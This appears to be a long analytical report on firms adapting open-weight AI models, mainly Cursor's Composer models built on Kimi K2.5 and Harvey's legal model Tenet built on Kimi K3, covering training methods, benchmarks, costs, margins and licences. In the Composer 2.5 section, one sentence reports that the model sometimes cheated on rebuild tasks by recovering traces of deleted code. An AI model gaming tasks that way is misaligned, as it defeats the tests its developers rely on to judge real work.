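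That result supports paying for continued pretraining before reinforcement learning. But three versions of one small model are weak evidence about a model more than 30 times as large. Cursor also compared the rewards at a fixed point in reinforcement learning, so a version with less pretraining might have caught up later.

The second stage was reinforcement learning inside a copy of Cursor. The model had the same tools as in the real product, for editing files, running commands and searching the code. Its scores depended on whether its code worked and on coding style, clear communication and good habits. For example, the model lost points if it wrote a to-do list and left items unfinished. A firm that rents Claude can adapt its harness to the model but cannot retrain the model this way.

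Long tasks can produce more text than a model can process at once. Composer 2 therefore pauses to summarise its progress and continues from the summary. Cursor applied the final reward to the summaries as well as the code, so the model learned which details it would need later.

Cursor also wanted quick answers to easy requests. It subtracted a penalty that depends on effort x, which combines tokens, tool calls and turns:

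C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The settings k and q determine the shape of the curve. With invented values of k = 1 and q = 2, for example, the formula simplifies to x/(1 + x). The first unit of effort would then add 0.5 to the penalty, and the tenth would add less than 0.01. The model would therefore be penalized heavily for taking extra steps on an easy request but very little for persisting with a hard one.

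As Cursor trained Composer 2, the model's average score and its best score across several attempts both rose. This suggests that it learned to solve some problems it could not solve before. Some researchers think, by contrast, that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, a firm could get much of the benefit by running the base model several times and keeping the best attempt.

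### Scores and prices in March 2026

The table gives scores from Cursor's technical report and prices per million input and output tokens. The price for unmodified Kimi K2.5 is what Fireworks AI (2026) charges to host it. Other developers reported the scores in brackets for their own models.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | $0.50 / $2.50 |
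| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 | $3.50 / $17.50 |
| Kimi K2.5, unmodified | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) | $0.60 / $2.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) | $5.00 / $25.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) | $2.50 / $15.00 |

The comparison with unmodified Kimi K2.5 is the best guide to what Cursor's training added. The gain was 25 points on CursorBench. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal, it was 14 points using Cursor's measurement of Kimi and 11 using Moonshot's. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, it was almost 9 points using Cursor's measurement and less than 1 using Moonshot's. Kimi apparently worked much better with Moonshot's harness and settings, so some of the gain may come from fitting the model to Cursor's harness rather than from greater coding ability.

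CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, consists of tasks from its engineers' real coding sessions, and outsiders cannot run it. Cursor has sensible reasons for using it, since public benchmarks leak into training data and their tasks are often small and unusually well described. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and its description is much shorter. But Cursor also trained Composer 2 on similar work in the same harness, which probably helps it against models that other companies trained for different tools. That matters less for judging whether the model suits Cursor's product than for judging its general coding ability.

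An outside test supports this. Synopticon Research's *Moonshot Built the Engine. Cursor Sold the Car* (2026) cites results from the software company Vercel on tasks in Next.js, a tool for building websites. Composer 2 in Cursor passed 76% of them, while Kimi K2.5 in a different harness, OpenCode, passed 19%. When Vercel supplied a file of documentation, the scores rose to 95% and 52%. Kimi therefore gained 33 points without further training but remained 43 points behind. Because the models ran in different harnesses, the test can't show how much of that gap came from training.

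Composer 2 was cheap mainly because its base model, Kimi K2.5, was cheap. The unmodified base cost about the same, and Cursor's training improved the results at roughly that price. Cursor made a faster version the default and charged $1.50 and $7.50 for it, which was more than the headline price but still half the price of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 4.6.

### The missing name

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) attributed the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run" without naming the base model. According to Synopticon, a developer noticed within a day that Cursor's software identified the model by a name beginning with "kimi-k2p5", but The Decoder credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time.

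The omission also raised a licensing question. Kimi K2.5's public licence, like Kimi K2's, requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Cursor reportedly had more than $2 billion in annual revenue, or about $167 million a month, so under that licence it should have shown users the words "Kimi K2.5".

In a public statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". That agreement may have replaced the display condition, but Moonshot did not confirm this or say whether it was paid.

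The Decoder suspects that Cursor kept quiet to avoid admitting that it could not build its own frontier model. Cursor later became much more open. Its technical report names Kimi K2.5 and explains why Cursor chose it, and Rush thanks the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

### What "a quarter" counts

Cursor defended itself by saying that most of the work was its own. Its employee Lee Robinson said roughly a quarter came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's training. The Decoder describes this as a quarter of the pretraining, but it makes more sense as a quarter of all the computing, because the rest included fine-tuning. Sanger also described continued pretraining and reinforcement learning together as "a 4× scale-up".

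Synopticon used these statements to estimate Cursor's spending. From Kimi K2.5's 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it estimated that training the model took 3.84 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and cost about $8.8 million. If Sanger meant that total computing was four times the base model's, Cursor spent about $26 million and the base accounts for 25% of the computing. If Sanger meant that Cursor added four times the base model's computing, it spent about $35 million and the base accounts for 20%. These are rough outside estimates that Cursor has not confirmed.

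Both percentages may be too low. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on top of an earlier model, Kimi-K2-Base, according to Microsoft's *FW Kimi K2.5*. If Kimi-K2-Base took as much computing to train as Moonshot's later training did, the base's share rises to 40% on the first reading (two parts out of five) and 33% on the second (two out of six).

A share of computing also leaves out Moonshot's failed experiments, its data and its researchers' salaries, which could easily have cost more than the $8.8 million final training run. Equal amounts of computing also don't produce equal improvements. Synopticon calculates that Moonshot's step from Kimi K2 to K2.5 added 23 points on Terminal-Bench and 26 on SWE-bench Multilingual, while Cursor's more expensive training added 11 and 1. This comparison understates what Cursor's training achieved, since it leaves out CursorBench, where Cursor gained most, and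 the last few points on a benchmark are usually the hardest to get.

Cursor could have afforded even $35 million for training. If it spent half its revenue on running models, as Synopticon assumes, that came to about $1 billion a year. Cutting that spending by 3.5% would have paid for the training within a year.

### Composer 2.5 and the independent tests

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May and this time named its base model, the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one type, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it well enough to pass the original tests. The model sometimes cheated by recovering traces of the deleted code.

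Cursor also changed how it used reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a single score at the end gives little information about which of several hundred steps went wrong. If the model tried to use a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and recorded how the reminder changed the model's choice. It then trained the model to make the better choice without the reminder.

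Composer 2.5 came third in Artificial Analysis's coding index with a score of 63, behind Claude Code with Opus 4.7 (67) and Codex with GPT-5.5 (65), both at very high reasoning settings. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a task cost $0.44 on average with the fast version of Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also scored lower than Composer 2.5 when they ran in Cursor's command-line tool. By this measure, Cursor's adapted model was the best one it could use in that tool and one of the cheapest.

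The cost of checking the work could still change a customer's choice. If the index scores were simple success rates and a customer repeated each task until it succeeded, Claude Code would be cheaper only if each check cost more than about $58, or about 35 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. A programmer who can check a change in five minutes should therefore prefer Composer 2.5, but a company that needs a long security review of every attempt might not.

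Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 on CursorBench. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher at their highest settings and slightly lower at their defaults. Cursor regularly updates the benchmark, so the small rise from Composer 2's 61.3 may understate the improvement. The standard version's price stayed the same, but the fast version, still the default, doubled in price to $3 for input and $15 for output.

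### Two explanations for training from scratch

Cursor had already begun to look beyond adapting other firms' models. On 21 April it announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. Cursor said it had wanted to push its training much further but was "bottlenecked by compute". SpaceX received the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said that it and SpaceXAI, as the AI business is now called, were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total computing.

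Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX would go ahead with the purchase and pay in shares, days after its stock market debut. SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code and Codex. The purchase closed on 14 August.

One explanation is that adaptation was a step towards frontier training. Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning in Composer 1.5 and added continued pretraining in Composer 2, so training from scratch was the obvious next stage. It could reuse its practice environments, training software and staff. Cursor was also limited in what it could change in someone else's model. According to the technical report, there is "considerable room for development" in the architecture, but a firm that downloads the weights largely inherits that architecture.

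Cursor's finances suggest that a rich partner mattered more. If Synopticon is right that Composer 2 took $35–44 million of computing, including Moonshot's share, ten times as much computing would cost around $350–440 million before any failed experiments. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts Cursor's annualised revenue at $4 billion and its gross margin at about −20%. On those figures, Cursor was losing about $800 million a year serving its customers, before paying for research.

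Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026) says Cursor was reportedly hours from closing a $2 billion funding round when it signed with SpaceX. Losses of $800 million a year plus a $400 million training run each year would have used up that money in 20 months. Cursor could probably have paid for one large model on its own, but not for the regular replacements that a frontier developer needs.

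Both explanations are partly right. Sacra argues that SpaceX wanted Cursor's records of programmers' edits to build a better coding model. Composer showed that Cursor's team knew how to train models on coding tasks, which probably made the company more attractive to buy. SpaceX's computing power best explains the timing of the change. Without such a partner, a firm that adapts others' models would more likely have moved to the next open-weight base.

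Cursor's negative margin is some evidence against the claim that adaptation repairs a firm's finances. Composer 2 had been on sale for months when SpaceX decided to buy Cursor, yet Cursor was still spending about $1.20 to serve customers for every dollar they paid. But many customers may have kept choosing Claude and GPT models, and the loss might have been larger without Composer.

The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July. SpaceXAI used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips to train it, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*. It was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, according to NeuronFeed. Cursor called it "our most powerful model yet". It may not be the model that Cursor announced in May. It cost $2 for input and $6 for output, more than the standard Composer 2.5 and less than the fast version.

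Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that even SpaceXAI didn't claim to beat its competitors' largest and latest models. Musk called Grok 4.5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.7, according to The Information. Composer 2.5 had already come close to Opus 4.7 in May, so the extra computing power didn't immediately bring Cursor to the frontier.

### OpenAI's withdrawal and return

The purchase soon put Cursor's supply of other models at risk. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract let OpenAI cancel within a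 limited time after a change of owner.

Musk replied, "I couldn't care less." Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Michael Truell, another of Cursor's founders, was more conciliatory and said Cursor was talking to OpenAI. Within hours, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity to support Claude in Cursor.

Hart (2026), in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*, reports Truell's claim that OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic. Truell had an interest in making the loss of these models look small, and their share of traffic doesn't show how much they were worth to Cursor. If OpenAI's tokens cost four times as much as the average of the others, for example, 5% of the tokens would make up about 17% of the model bill. Programmers may also have saved OpenAI's models for their hardest problems, and a customer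 who needs one only once a week could still leave if Cursor stopped offering it.

The research firm IDC (2026) expected the withdrawal to weaken Cursor and make it more dependent on Anthropic. Programmers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, but Cursor could no longer have managed the billing or chosen between models for them. Cursor's own model reduced its need for OpenAI, but it still depended on suppliers that competed with it.

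OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access to its models. When 12 November came, it extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had renamed Cursor that week to Grok Build, the name of SpaceXAI's existing coding agent. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold.

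OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, the issue it had complained about. SpaceX kept access to some of the strongest coding models even though it now had Grok. If those models had mattered as little as the 5% figure implies, SpaceX would have had less reason to accept new restrictions to keep them.

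## Harvey's legal model: whether adaptation repairs profit margins

Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, seems to have had better financial results from adaptation than Cursor. Its gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June, according to a Bloomberg report that Constantin summarises. In August, Harvey released Tenet, a model it adapted from Moonshot's Kimi K3, after which the margin turned positive again. But Bloomberg's sources also credited other changes in how Harvey uses AI, and Harvey declined to comment on the figures.

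### How heavier use turned a profit into a loss

Suppose a customer pays a fixed $100 a month and uses $50 of model computing, which gives a gross margin of 50%. If the customer then uses ten times as many tokens and each token costs 70% less, the model bill rises to $150 and the margin falls to minus 50%.

Harvey's monthly token use rose sharply after it updated its AI agents in March. Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens* reports that use went from 1 trillion tokens in January to an estimated 13 trillion in June. Annual recurring revenue grew much more slowly, from $100 million in August 2025 to $300 million in June.

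A rough estimate assumes that Harvey's revenue in January was running at $200 million a year and that model use was its only direct cost. A 50% margin then means that Harvey spent about $8.3 million on models that month, or $8.30 per million tokens. In June, with $25 million of revenue and a margin of minus 50%, it spent $37.5 million, or about $2.90 per million tokens. By this estimate, its cost per token fell by about two thirds, but its total spending on models more than quadrupled.

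To break even, Harvey had to cut its direct costs from $1.50 to $1 per dollar of revenue. Annualised revenue had grown to $350 million in August, according to Dina (2026) in *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation*. If the model bill had stayed at its June level, that growth would have raised the margin only to about minus 29%.

### How Harvey made Tenet

Harvey trained Tenet with Fireworks AI, the hosting company. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 practice environments, each built around an invented legal matter. The model gets a short request, like one from a law firm partner, and a folder that mixes important documents with minor ones. It has to find the legal issues itself and write the finished document, which can take more than 1,000 turns.

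According to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey hired lawyers, some through the data companies Mercor and Snorkel, to invent the disputes and case files. It used no customer data. Unlike Intercom's customer records, such practice cases are available to any competitor that can afford to hire lawyers to write them.

Another model, Kimi K2.6, graded each attempt against a checklist that lawyers helped prepare. The checklists average about 50 points, such as whether the memo states a certain fact or cites the right document. The reward depended on the share of points passed and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect score.

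The model tried each task eight times. If r is the reward for one attempt, m the average of the eight and s a measure of how much they vary, training adjusted the model towards or away from that attempt according to

(r − m) / s

An attempt that beats the average gets a positive number, so the model becomes more likely to work that way again. Harvey also favored attempts that did equally good work with fewer tokens.

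Harvey used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Those weights are stored in large grids. For each grid, LoRA trains two much narrower ones and adds their product to the original. Harvey's narrow grids were 64 numbers wide. For a hypothetical 4,000 by 4,000 grid, which has 16 million weights, Harvey would train 2 × 4,000 × 64 = 512,000 numbers, or about 3% as many.

### What the training cost

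Training used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. Harvey hasn't said what it paid. At $13 an hour, the most Anthropic has paid to rent a chip short-term, the chips would have cost about $2.8 million.

A long contract would cost much less. Prices in CoreWeave's new contracts are moving towards $20 to $25 a year per watt of capacity. If a B300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, each one would cost $4.60 to $5.70 an hour, and the whole run would cost $1.0–1.2 million.

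The chips may not have been the largest expense. If a lawyer spent ten hours on each environment at $200 an hour, the environments alone would have cost $3.5 million. Harvey also had to pay its researchers, run the grading model and test alternatives to it. It trained separate models for reviewing company mergers, extracting data from documents and searching a law firm's past work. The total could plausibly have been $10 million.

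Companies normally count spending on training as research, so it doesn't reduce gross margin. A firm could spend $10 million on training to save $5 million on model use and still report a better gross margin. The recovery in Harvey's gross margin therefore doesn't show by itself that adapting Kimi K3 was profitable.

### What the scores measure

Harvey tested Tenet mainly on the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which it designed itself. The headline score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the model's work meets every point on the checklist. Fireworks AI gives these results:

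| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, held-out tasks | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, held-out tasks | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law (from Mercor) | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation (from the legal company Crosby) | 49.3% | 55.5% |

All-pass scoring makes small improvements look large. If mistakes on a 50-point checklist were independent, a model that passes 95.6% of points would complete about 10.8% of tasks, and one that passes 96.8% would complete about 19.7%. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, but Tenet may still have nearly doubled its score by passing only a point or two more on each checklist.

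Fireworks AI defends the strict standard by arguing that a report catching eight of ten risks in a deal is "materially incomplete". That is fair if nobody checks the report. But a lawyer who reviews the draft anyway may save hours even if it misses one point. That lawyer would hardly notice some of the improvement that doubled the score.

The samples are also small. Tenet completed about 11 more of LAB's 120 held-out tasks than Kimi K3 did. If the two models' results are treated as independent samples, they are consistent with a true gain of anywhere from zero to 18 points. The uncertainty is probably smaller than that because both models attempted the same tasks. LAB Contracts has only 50 held-out tasks, so a two-point gain there means one more completed task.

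Some of the gain on APEX Agents came from the harness. Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness but compared it with the score Mercor had published for Kimi K3. The unmodified Kimi K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in the same harness, so the harness accounts for about 9 of the 15 points and training for about 6. On Redline Bench, Harvey used Crosby's harness and Tenet still gained 6 points, which is better evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar work.

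A Stanford student project raises the same doubt about legal adaptation more generally. In *GRPO Didn't Pass the Bar (But the Harness Did)*, Nguyen and Reilly tried to train the advantages of a legal harness into Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to Harvey's. As the title indicates, the harness worked but the training didn't. In Harvey's work on mergers, however, training did help. A new harness brought the open-weight GLM-5.2 to 46% of checklist points, slightly above the best existing system, and training raised it to 60%.

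### Why testers disagree about the same model

Harvey took Kimi K3's LAB score of 10.8% from the testing company Vals AI. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 for Legal Work* (2026) cites a score of 26.7% from Artificial Analysis, which tested the same unmodified model. The 26.7% score is higher than Tenet's score in Harvey's test.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the company's version differs from the original by using its own harness, leaving out Harvey's tools for producing documents, and having a single Gemini model grade the work. If a task grows too long for the model, the harness condenses the earlier material, but in the original the attempt would have failed. Vals AI used Harvey's tools and averaged the verdicts of one OpenAI judge and one Anthropic judge.

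With 50 points to pass, small differences in grading can change a score a lot. By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3's score would rise from 10.8% to 26.7% if a judge accepted 97.4% of its points instead of 95.6%. But Kimi K2.6 scored 0% on the Artificial Analysis version and 11% in a test by Fireworks AI, so the Artificial Analysis version isn't simply easier.

Vals AI has since changed its version of the test. Its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that Harvey removed 17 checklist points that no model could satisfy and added a tool that lets a model declare its work finished. Tenet had used such a tool in August, but Kimi K3 had not. With these and other fixes, Kimi K3's score rose to 12.9%, so part of Tenet's 9-point lead may have come from differences in the test.

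Newer general models have also caught up. On 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the Vals AI ranking with 27.1%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 25.0%. Vals AI doesn't list Tenet. If Tenet gained the same two points from the fixes as its base did, it would still trail five models that Harvey didn't help train.

This has happened to Harvey before. Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025) reports that Harvey stopped promoting an earlier legal model after general models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all beat it on Harvey's own benchmark. Harvey can respond more quickly this time because it can reuse its environments on a new base model. Muse Spark Open is one option because Meta published its weights in October (Patience, 2026, in *Edition 15*). But it took almost four hours and cost $13.63 per task in the Vals AI test, over three times as much as Kimi K3.

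### The cost of a legal task

Harvey says costs stayed stable, but its preview shows them only in a chart. Fireworks AI gives exact figures of $5.92 per LAB task for Tenet and $5.62 for Kimi K3. In an earlier test on 100 LAB tasks, Fireworks AI estimated other models' costs from list prices. The table's last column divides the cost per task by the share of tasks passed.

| Model | Test | Cost per task | All-pass rate | Cost per task passed |
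|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Earlier | $9.54 | 14% | $68 |
| GPT-5.5 | Earlier | $5.60 | 11% | $51 |
| GLM 5.1, with advice from Opus 4.7 | Earlier | $3.68 | 18% | $20 |
| Kimi K2.6, unmodified | Earlier | $0.75 | 11% | $7 |
| Kimi K2.6, adapted | Earlier | $0.84 | 15% | $6 |
| Kimi K3, unmodified | August | $5.62 | 10.8% | $52 |
| Tenet | August | $5.92 | 19.7% | $30 |

The two tests used different tasks and conditions, so only large differences between their results mean much. Tenet cost about seven times as much per task as the adapted Kimi K2.6, mainly because of its base model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, compared with $4 for Kimi K2.6. In another test of office work, Kimi K3 cost $10.57 per task, making it one of the most expensive models to run (Artificial Analysis (2026)).

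How soon Harvey breaks even depends heavily on which rented model Tenet replaces. Tenet saves $3.62 per task when it replaces Opus 4.7. Vals AI found that Kimi K3 uses about 7.5 million tokens per task, so Harvey's 13 trillion tokens in June were equivalent to about 1.7 million tasks. If Tenet did a tenth of that work, it would save about $630,000 a month. At that rate, Harvey would recover $2.8 million of chip costs in four to five months. Recovering a total cost of $10 million would take 16 months, whereas Moonshot released a successor to Kimi K3 in about four months.

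The saving could be much larger. Blockchain News reports that in Harvey's own study, Opus 4.7 cost $50.90 per task, more than five times the Fireworks AI estimate. At that price, Tenet would save $7.8 million a month on the same amount of work and repay $10 million in about six weeks. An agent's cost depends so much on the harness and settings that a firm should measure it on its own tasks before deciding to adapt a model.

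Tenet costs 32 cents more per task than GPT-5.5 but completes about 9 more tasks in every 100. The extra cost is worthwhile if each additional completed task is worth more than about $3.70, the price of less than two minutes of a lawyer's time at $200 an hour. So quality could easily justify Tenet even if it costs as much as a rented model. But if customers pay a fixed subscription, better work doesn't immediately repair Harvey's margin, because it raises revenue only when it brings in new customers or persuades existing ones to stay or pay more.

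### What probably repaired the margin

Harvey introduced Tenet on 20 August as a research preview and said it still needed more computing to move the work "from research to production". Bloomberg reported the recovery in margins only a month later, so Tenet is unlikely to have handled most of Harvey's work by then.

Even a complete switch to Tenet might barely have made Harvey's margin positive. If all of Harvey's direct costs in June were for Opus 4.7 at the Fireworks AI estimate, replacing it with Tenet would have cut them by 38%, from $1.50 to $0.93 per dollar of revenue, for a margin of 7%. Moving only a quarter of the work would have left the margin at about minus 36%. Tenet would have helped more if Harvey had been using a lot of Claude Fable 5, which cost more than twice as much per task as Opus 4.8 in Artificial Analysis's July test.

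Smaller models could have saved more. Harvey and the AI company Applied Compute adapted GLM-5.2 to extract data from large sets of documents. They report slightly better answers and much better citations, at about a tenth of the cost of the strongest alternatives. If such work made up 40% of Harvey's model bill, a share assumed here for illustration, this change alone would cut direct costs to $0.96 per dollar of revenue. Harvey said only that it would bring these models into its product over time.

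Harvey could also have benefited from OpenAI's price cuts in July and August without training anything, because it already sends each task to whichever model suits it.

Harvey may also have charged customers more. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* (2026) reported in July that Harvey was understood to be working on a new pricing model, and that its main rival, Legora, was moving to prices that reflect token use. If Harvey had billed customers for half of its June model costs, it would have collected $1.75 for every $1.50 it spent, a margin of 14% without an adapted model.

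Constantin reports that Anthropic claimed, on a slide at an investor forum, that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic obviously wants investors to believe this, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 9.2% on the November Vals AI ranking, below the unmodified Kimi K3. But Harvey's customers may have harder problems than those in the benchmark, or different ones.

A firm that needs Opus may not have to pay for it throughout a task. In the earlier Fireworks AI test, GLM 5.1 did most of the work and called Opus 4.7 for advice less than once per task on average. The share of tasks passed rose from 12% to 18%, and the cost rose by $2.47 per task. Even if Anthropic received all of that $2.47, it would earn only about a quarter of what it would get for doing the whole task. Anthropic could therefore lose most of its revenue from Harvey even if it is right about the hardest work.

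OpenAI, which both invests in Harvey and supplies it, now has its own legal model. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a stricter version that gives no credit for work with a serious hallucination, ranks OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 first with 20.8%, at $7.33 per task. The general GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% at its highest setting. The specialised model's higher score supports Harvey's belief that specialising in law is worthwhile, though Astra for Law also has a built-in legal search index. Harvey now has to compete with a specialised model from a company that can start from its own frontier base.

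### Decagon, Abridge, Ramp and AT&T

Other companies' results are weaker evidence about margins. Decagon's own models handle most of its customer queries, but we can't tell from this how much money it saves. Abridge is still building its clinical model on Nvidia's open weights.

Ramp raised $750 million in June and, according to Constantin, is considering training a model for the first time. But a speaker at a conference covered by AI Engineer (2026) said Ramp had already specialised an older model, so the company is presumably now considering something more ambitious than a light adjustment.

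The clearest saving is at AT&T, the American telephone company, which cut its AI bill by 56% and measured a 2% fall in quality after moving work to open models, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. The reported saving came from switching models, not from training one. AT&T's developers still use the leading models for complex coding, while cheaper ones do jobs such as summarising submitted code. A firm with a lot of easy work may therefore get most of the benefit without paying for adaptation.

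AT&T also uses AI mainly for its own work, so it can keep what it saves. Harvey competes for customers with Legora and the model developers, which can also use Kimi K3. If they reach similar costs, Harvey may have to pass much of its saving on to law firms. Those firms may then have to pass it on to their own clients, who increasingly expect lower bills because their lawyers use AI, according to Artificial Lawyer.

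## Who pays for the next base model, and on what terms

Harvey could make Tenet for perhaps $10 million because Moonshot had already paid to train Kimi K3. Every firm that adapts an open-weight model needs a supplier that will keep paying to train better ones. In 2026 investors and the suppliers' other businesses provided much of the money for this training, and some suppliers began asking large users to contribute.

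### What a supplier gains from free weights

The simplest reason to release weights is to sell hosting. Xu and colleagues cite Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models and charges companies to run them on its cloud. By August, developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen, and each developer is a possible cloud customer. AI Central reports that Alibaba wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years and has pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years. But other hosts can run Qwen too, and Alibaba earns nothing from developers who use them.

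Nvidia doesn't have this problem, since nearly every host buys its chips. If its open-weight Nemotron models added 0.1% to its quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, they would bring in about $116 million. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, a service for training open-weight models, and its own open-weight model, Inkling, may attract customers to Tinker.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 and kept its flagship models closed. It probably gained some goodwill, and developers who start with gpt-oss may later pay to use a stronger OpenAI model. Any income from a release like this is hard to estimate because it comes from selling something else.

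A free model can also hurt competitors. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving away its Llama models, while companies that sold similar models had to compete with a free one.

Governments have their own reasons to want open models. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next point was about security and control. Such political support makes releases easier, but somebody still has to pay for the training.

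### Investors have paid for much of it so far

Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $200 million in April, according to Creative Collaboration's *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (2026). The following month it raised more than $2 billion, about ten years of revenue at that rate. In June it was seeking up to $2 billion more, as Bloomberg reported in *China's Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026).

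That valuation was 150 times Moonshot's annualised revenue. Investors who pay that much expect revenue to grow enormously, so Moonshot has a strong reason to charge a larger share of the companies that use its models.

DeepSeek is raising even more. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) describes a round of at least $12 billion backed by the Chinese internet company Tencent. In effect, these investors subsidise firms such as Harvey. The subsidy may not last once Moonshot lists its shares and has to publish its losses.

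### Licences that charge large users

In July, Goldman Sachs predicted that Chinese developers would begin charging cloud platforms to host their models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Moonshot and Alibaba have both moved toward charging.

| Model | Conditions for large users |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
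| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models, and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months, need a separate agreement with Moonshot |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Similar display rule; companies that sell access to the model or build coding assistants on it need a separate agreement above $50 million in annual revenue |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No special conditions (Apache 2.0) |

Interconnected calls K3's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot wants up to 30% of hosts' revenue from K3. Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reports that Moonshot was negotiating with all three in August and had already signed similar agreements with smaller platforms. The three large companies had not yet agreed with Moonshot on how to divide the revenue or how it would check their token counts.

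A firm that adapts K3 for its own product usually doesn't need an agreement. According to Sacra, the licence exempts companies' internal use and products that use the model inside particular features. But most firms would still pay indirectly through hosting fees, because few can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on their own machines. A host that gives Moonshot 30% of its revenue must raise its price by 43% to keep the same amount (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43).

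A licence fee could remove most of Harvey's saving. If Tenet's cost of $5.92 per task doesn't already include the fee and the host passed it on in full, the cost would rise to $8.46, and the saving compared with Claude Opus 4.7 would fall from $3.62 to $1.08. Harvey could avoid the fee by renting chips and running the model itself, which makes sense if its hosting bill is large enough to justify hiring the engineers.

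Alibaba's terms are worse for a company like Cursor because they name coding assistants. Alibaba also sells a coding tool, Qwen Code, so a coding company that adapts Qwen3.8-Max to avoid depending on Anthropic could end up negotiating with another competitor.

The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max is also weaker than the one Alibaba hosts. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it cannot process images and lacks the million-token context window that lets the hosted version work with very long texts. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* suggests that Alibaba uses the free 27B model to win developers who will later pay for the larger one.

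Licence fees would have to grow a lot to pay for frontier training. To earn $1 billion a year from a 30% share, Moonshot would need hosts to sell $3.3 billion of K3 services a year. Fireworks' revenue from all its models had only just passed $1 billion a year in July.

### How a supplier chooses its fee and its openness

Xu and colleagues analyse a supplier's choice using a two-period model with three companies. In the first period, an established supplier offers the only base model, and an adapting firm builds a product on it. In the second period, a new supplier offers a competing base model, and the adapting firm can switch to it.

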